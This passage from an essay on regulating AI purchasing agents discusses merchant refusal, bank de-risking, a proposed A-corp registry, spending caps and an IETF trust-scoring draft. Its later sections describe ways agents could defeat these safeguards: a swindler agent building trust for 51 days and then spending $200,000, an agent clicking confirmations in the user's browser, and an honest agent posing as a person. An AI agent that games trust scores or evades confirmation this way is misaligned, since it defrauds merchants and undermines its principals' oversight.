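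Merchants may not want to sell to every registered agent. Suresh suggests tracking each agent's return rate and average order size across many shops, and notes that a trustworthy agent may still be unprofitable for a merchant. Verifying agents' identities could therefore make it easier for merchants to refuse an agent that is good at returning unsuitable goods for its principal.

### What banks did with similar rules

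Know-your-customer rules led some banks to stop serving whole classes of customers because they faced penalties for missing a criminal. This practice is known as de-risking. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, has criticised it as a way to avoid risk instead of managing it.

In a World Bank survey published in 2015, 28% of the money transfer companies that replied said they could no longer use banking services. Many of these companies send migrants' earnings to their families. The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop or restrict whole categories of customers. A small money transfer company or charity may bring a bank too little revenue to cover the cost of checking it.

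The banks usually knew who these customers were, so better credentials alone would not have kept the accounts open. An Agent Enabler could face the same calculation. Suppose it earns 0.5% of what an agent spends and pays $1,000 a year to vet and monitor the operator. It would lose money on any agent that spends less than $200,000 a year, even if it were certain the operator was honest.

The comparison has limits, because software can do much of the work of monitoring an agent and an enabler does not face the same penalties as a bank that launders money. Nobody has published a count of the agents that payment schemes have turned away, so widespread de-risking of small operators is plausible but has not been observed. It would become more likely if businesses faced legal penalties for accepting the wrong agent.

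### The proposal to make registration compulsory

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that the law eventually provide such checks through a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which identifiable people would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. A national registry would record each A-corp's owners, its agents' public keys and what each agent may do. A glove shop could then confirm within a second that a buyer's agent may spend up to $10,000 and that somebody is answerable for it.

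Arbel and colleagues accept that many businesses would ask for such credentials without being forced to, but they give four reasons why that would not be enough:

- A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to choose whom to deal with.
- A dishonest agent can lie about its identity.
- Some businesses, such as those that launder money, prefer anonymous customers.
- Others would rather not look, because checking costs money and a business that never checks can say it did not know.

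The proposed law would therefore require agents that take economically significant actions to register, and businesses to check them. A business that failed to check an agent might share liability for harm the agent caused, and unregistered agents might lose access to the financial system. People shopping for themselves would face no new checks. Shops would normally see only the A-corp's identity, but investigators could find the person behind it.

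A public registry would have advantages over Visa's. The law could require it to accept everyone who met published conditions and to give rejected applicants a right of appeal, and it wouldn't need to make a profit from each registrant. The third and fourth reasons also show a weakness in all voluntary schemes, since the businesses most useful to criminals have the least interest in joining.

The first reason is a good argument for registration but a weak one for refusal. A pedestrian needs to know whom to sue, but isn't affected by whether a glove shop turns away unregistered buyers.

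The duty on businesses is also hard to apply, because a shop often cannot tell that a customer is an agent. Perplexity's Assistant acts through the user's own browser, and Loosemore warns that a service may receive the same login and device signals from such an agent as from a person. A shop that feared liability could check every customer, but that would break the promise to people shopping for themselves. If it checked only agents that declared themselves, operators would have another reason to hide their agents.

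Liability would also make shops too cautious. Suppose a shop earns $20 on an order but might have to pay $10,000 if it accepts an agent whose registration turns out to be invalid. By the break-even rule, it should refuse any agent with more than a 0.2% chance of causing that loss. A new operator with an unfamiliar credential could easily exceed that limit, as small money transfer companies did with banks. The law could reduce this problem by protecting any shop that made the required check in good faith.

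Arbel and colleagues compare their registry to the certificate system for websites, which already handles billions of checks a day. But Chrome began labelling all sites without a certificate "Not Secure" only in 2018, after Let's Encrypt had made certificates free and automatic, and users can still open those sites. Most certificates prove that the holder controls a web address, not who owns the site. Agents are far less prepared, because at the end of 2025 almost none of the widely used agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed signed their requests.

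Arbel and colleagues also offer a lighter version, limited to high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. It would shut out fewer honest agents, and the possible losses in these fields are large enough to justify more checking. An agent that moves patients' records or a company's savings is a better candidate for compulsory registration than one that buys gloves.

### Limiting what an agent can do

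In a briefing for the consultancy Public Digital, Loosemore proposes that services check an agent's credential when it has one, but also limit the actions they allow. A service would cap spending, ask the person to confirm anything unusual, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo mistakes. These measures would apply to every customer, so they would work even when the service doesn't know it is dealing with an agent.

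The briefing is somewhat inconsistent. Its diagram for agents that declare themselves includes the rule "No signature, no entry", while the text says that many agents will arrive without evidence and recommends limiting what they do. If a service applied both the rule and the limits, an honest agent without a signature would do better to pose as a person.

The confirmation must also reach the user through a channel the agent doesn't control. An agent operating the user's browser can click "yes" on a web page as easily as the user can, but it would find it harder to answer a message sent to the user's phone.

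Sharif (2026), in *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions*, proposes spending limits that rise with an agent's record. Sharif submitted the draft to the IETF as an individual in March, and the IETF has not endorsed it. A "Trust Authority" would score each agent from 0 to 100. Five factors would count equally: whether its code matches its description, its share of successful transactions, how consistently it behaves, how long it has been active and how few anomalies it has caused. Successful payments would then add up to 30 points. The score sets the limits:

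| Score | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Minimum wait before the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | $0 | $0 | None |
| 20–39 | $10 | $50 | 7 days |
| 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 14 days |
| 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 30 days |
| 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | – |

The limits serve the same purpose as a newcomer's dues, and they are less harsh than refusal because a new agent can start with small purchases. A swindler cannot get around them just by creating more agents, because all of a developer's agents share a daily limit. Payments between a developer's own agents do not improve those agents' scores.

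The draft's rules would still delay or block some honest agents. A new agent for the dental practice would have to wait at least three weeks before it could place a $200 order. If it then bought gloves only once a month, it could lose ten points for inactivity. An agent with 65 points would drop to 55, which would put a $200 order over its limit until it made a smaller purchase. An agent on the $10 level that bought three $9 items within an hour would be blocked, because the draft treats payments close to the limit as attempts to test the limit.

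By contrast, a swindler could reach the highest level in 51 days by behaving well, then spend $200,000 in one day. Gatta and colleagues' model suggests that an agent with this much to gain may well decide to use its good reputation to cheat. The shared daily limit also works only if the Trust Authority can stop one person from registering as several developers, which requires some identity check. That authority would be another gatekeeper. The draft advises platforms to keep serving agents they have already verified, and to refuse new ones, if the authority goes offline.

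Making payments reversible moves the risk from buyers to merchants. Suresh expects some customers to regret a purchase and falsely claim that their agent "went rogue". If the glove shop earns $20 on a $200 order, a false claim that costs it $180 in gloves cancels the profit from nine honest orders. The shop should accept reversible orders from unidentified agents only if fewer than one in ten will lead to false claims. With a signed mandate, it could show what the customer authorised and contest the claim.
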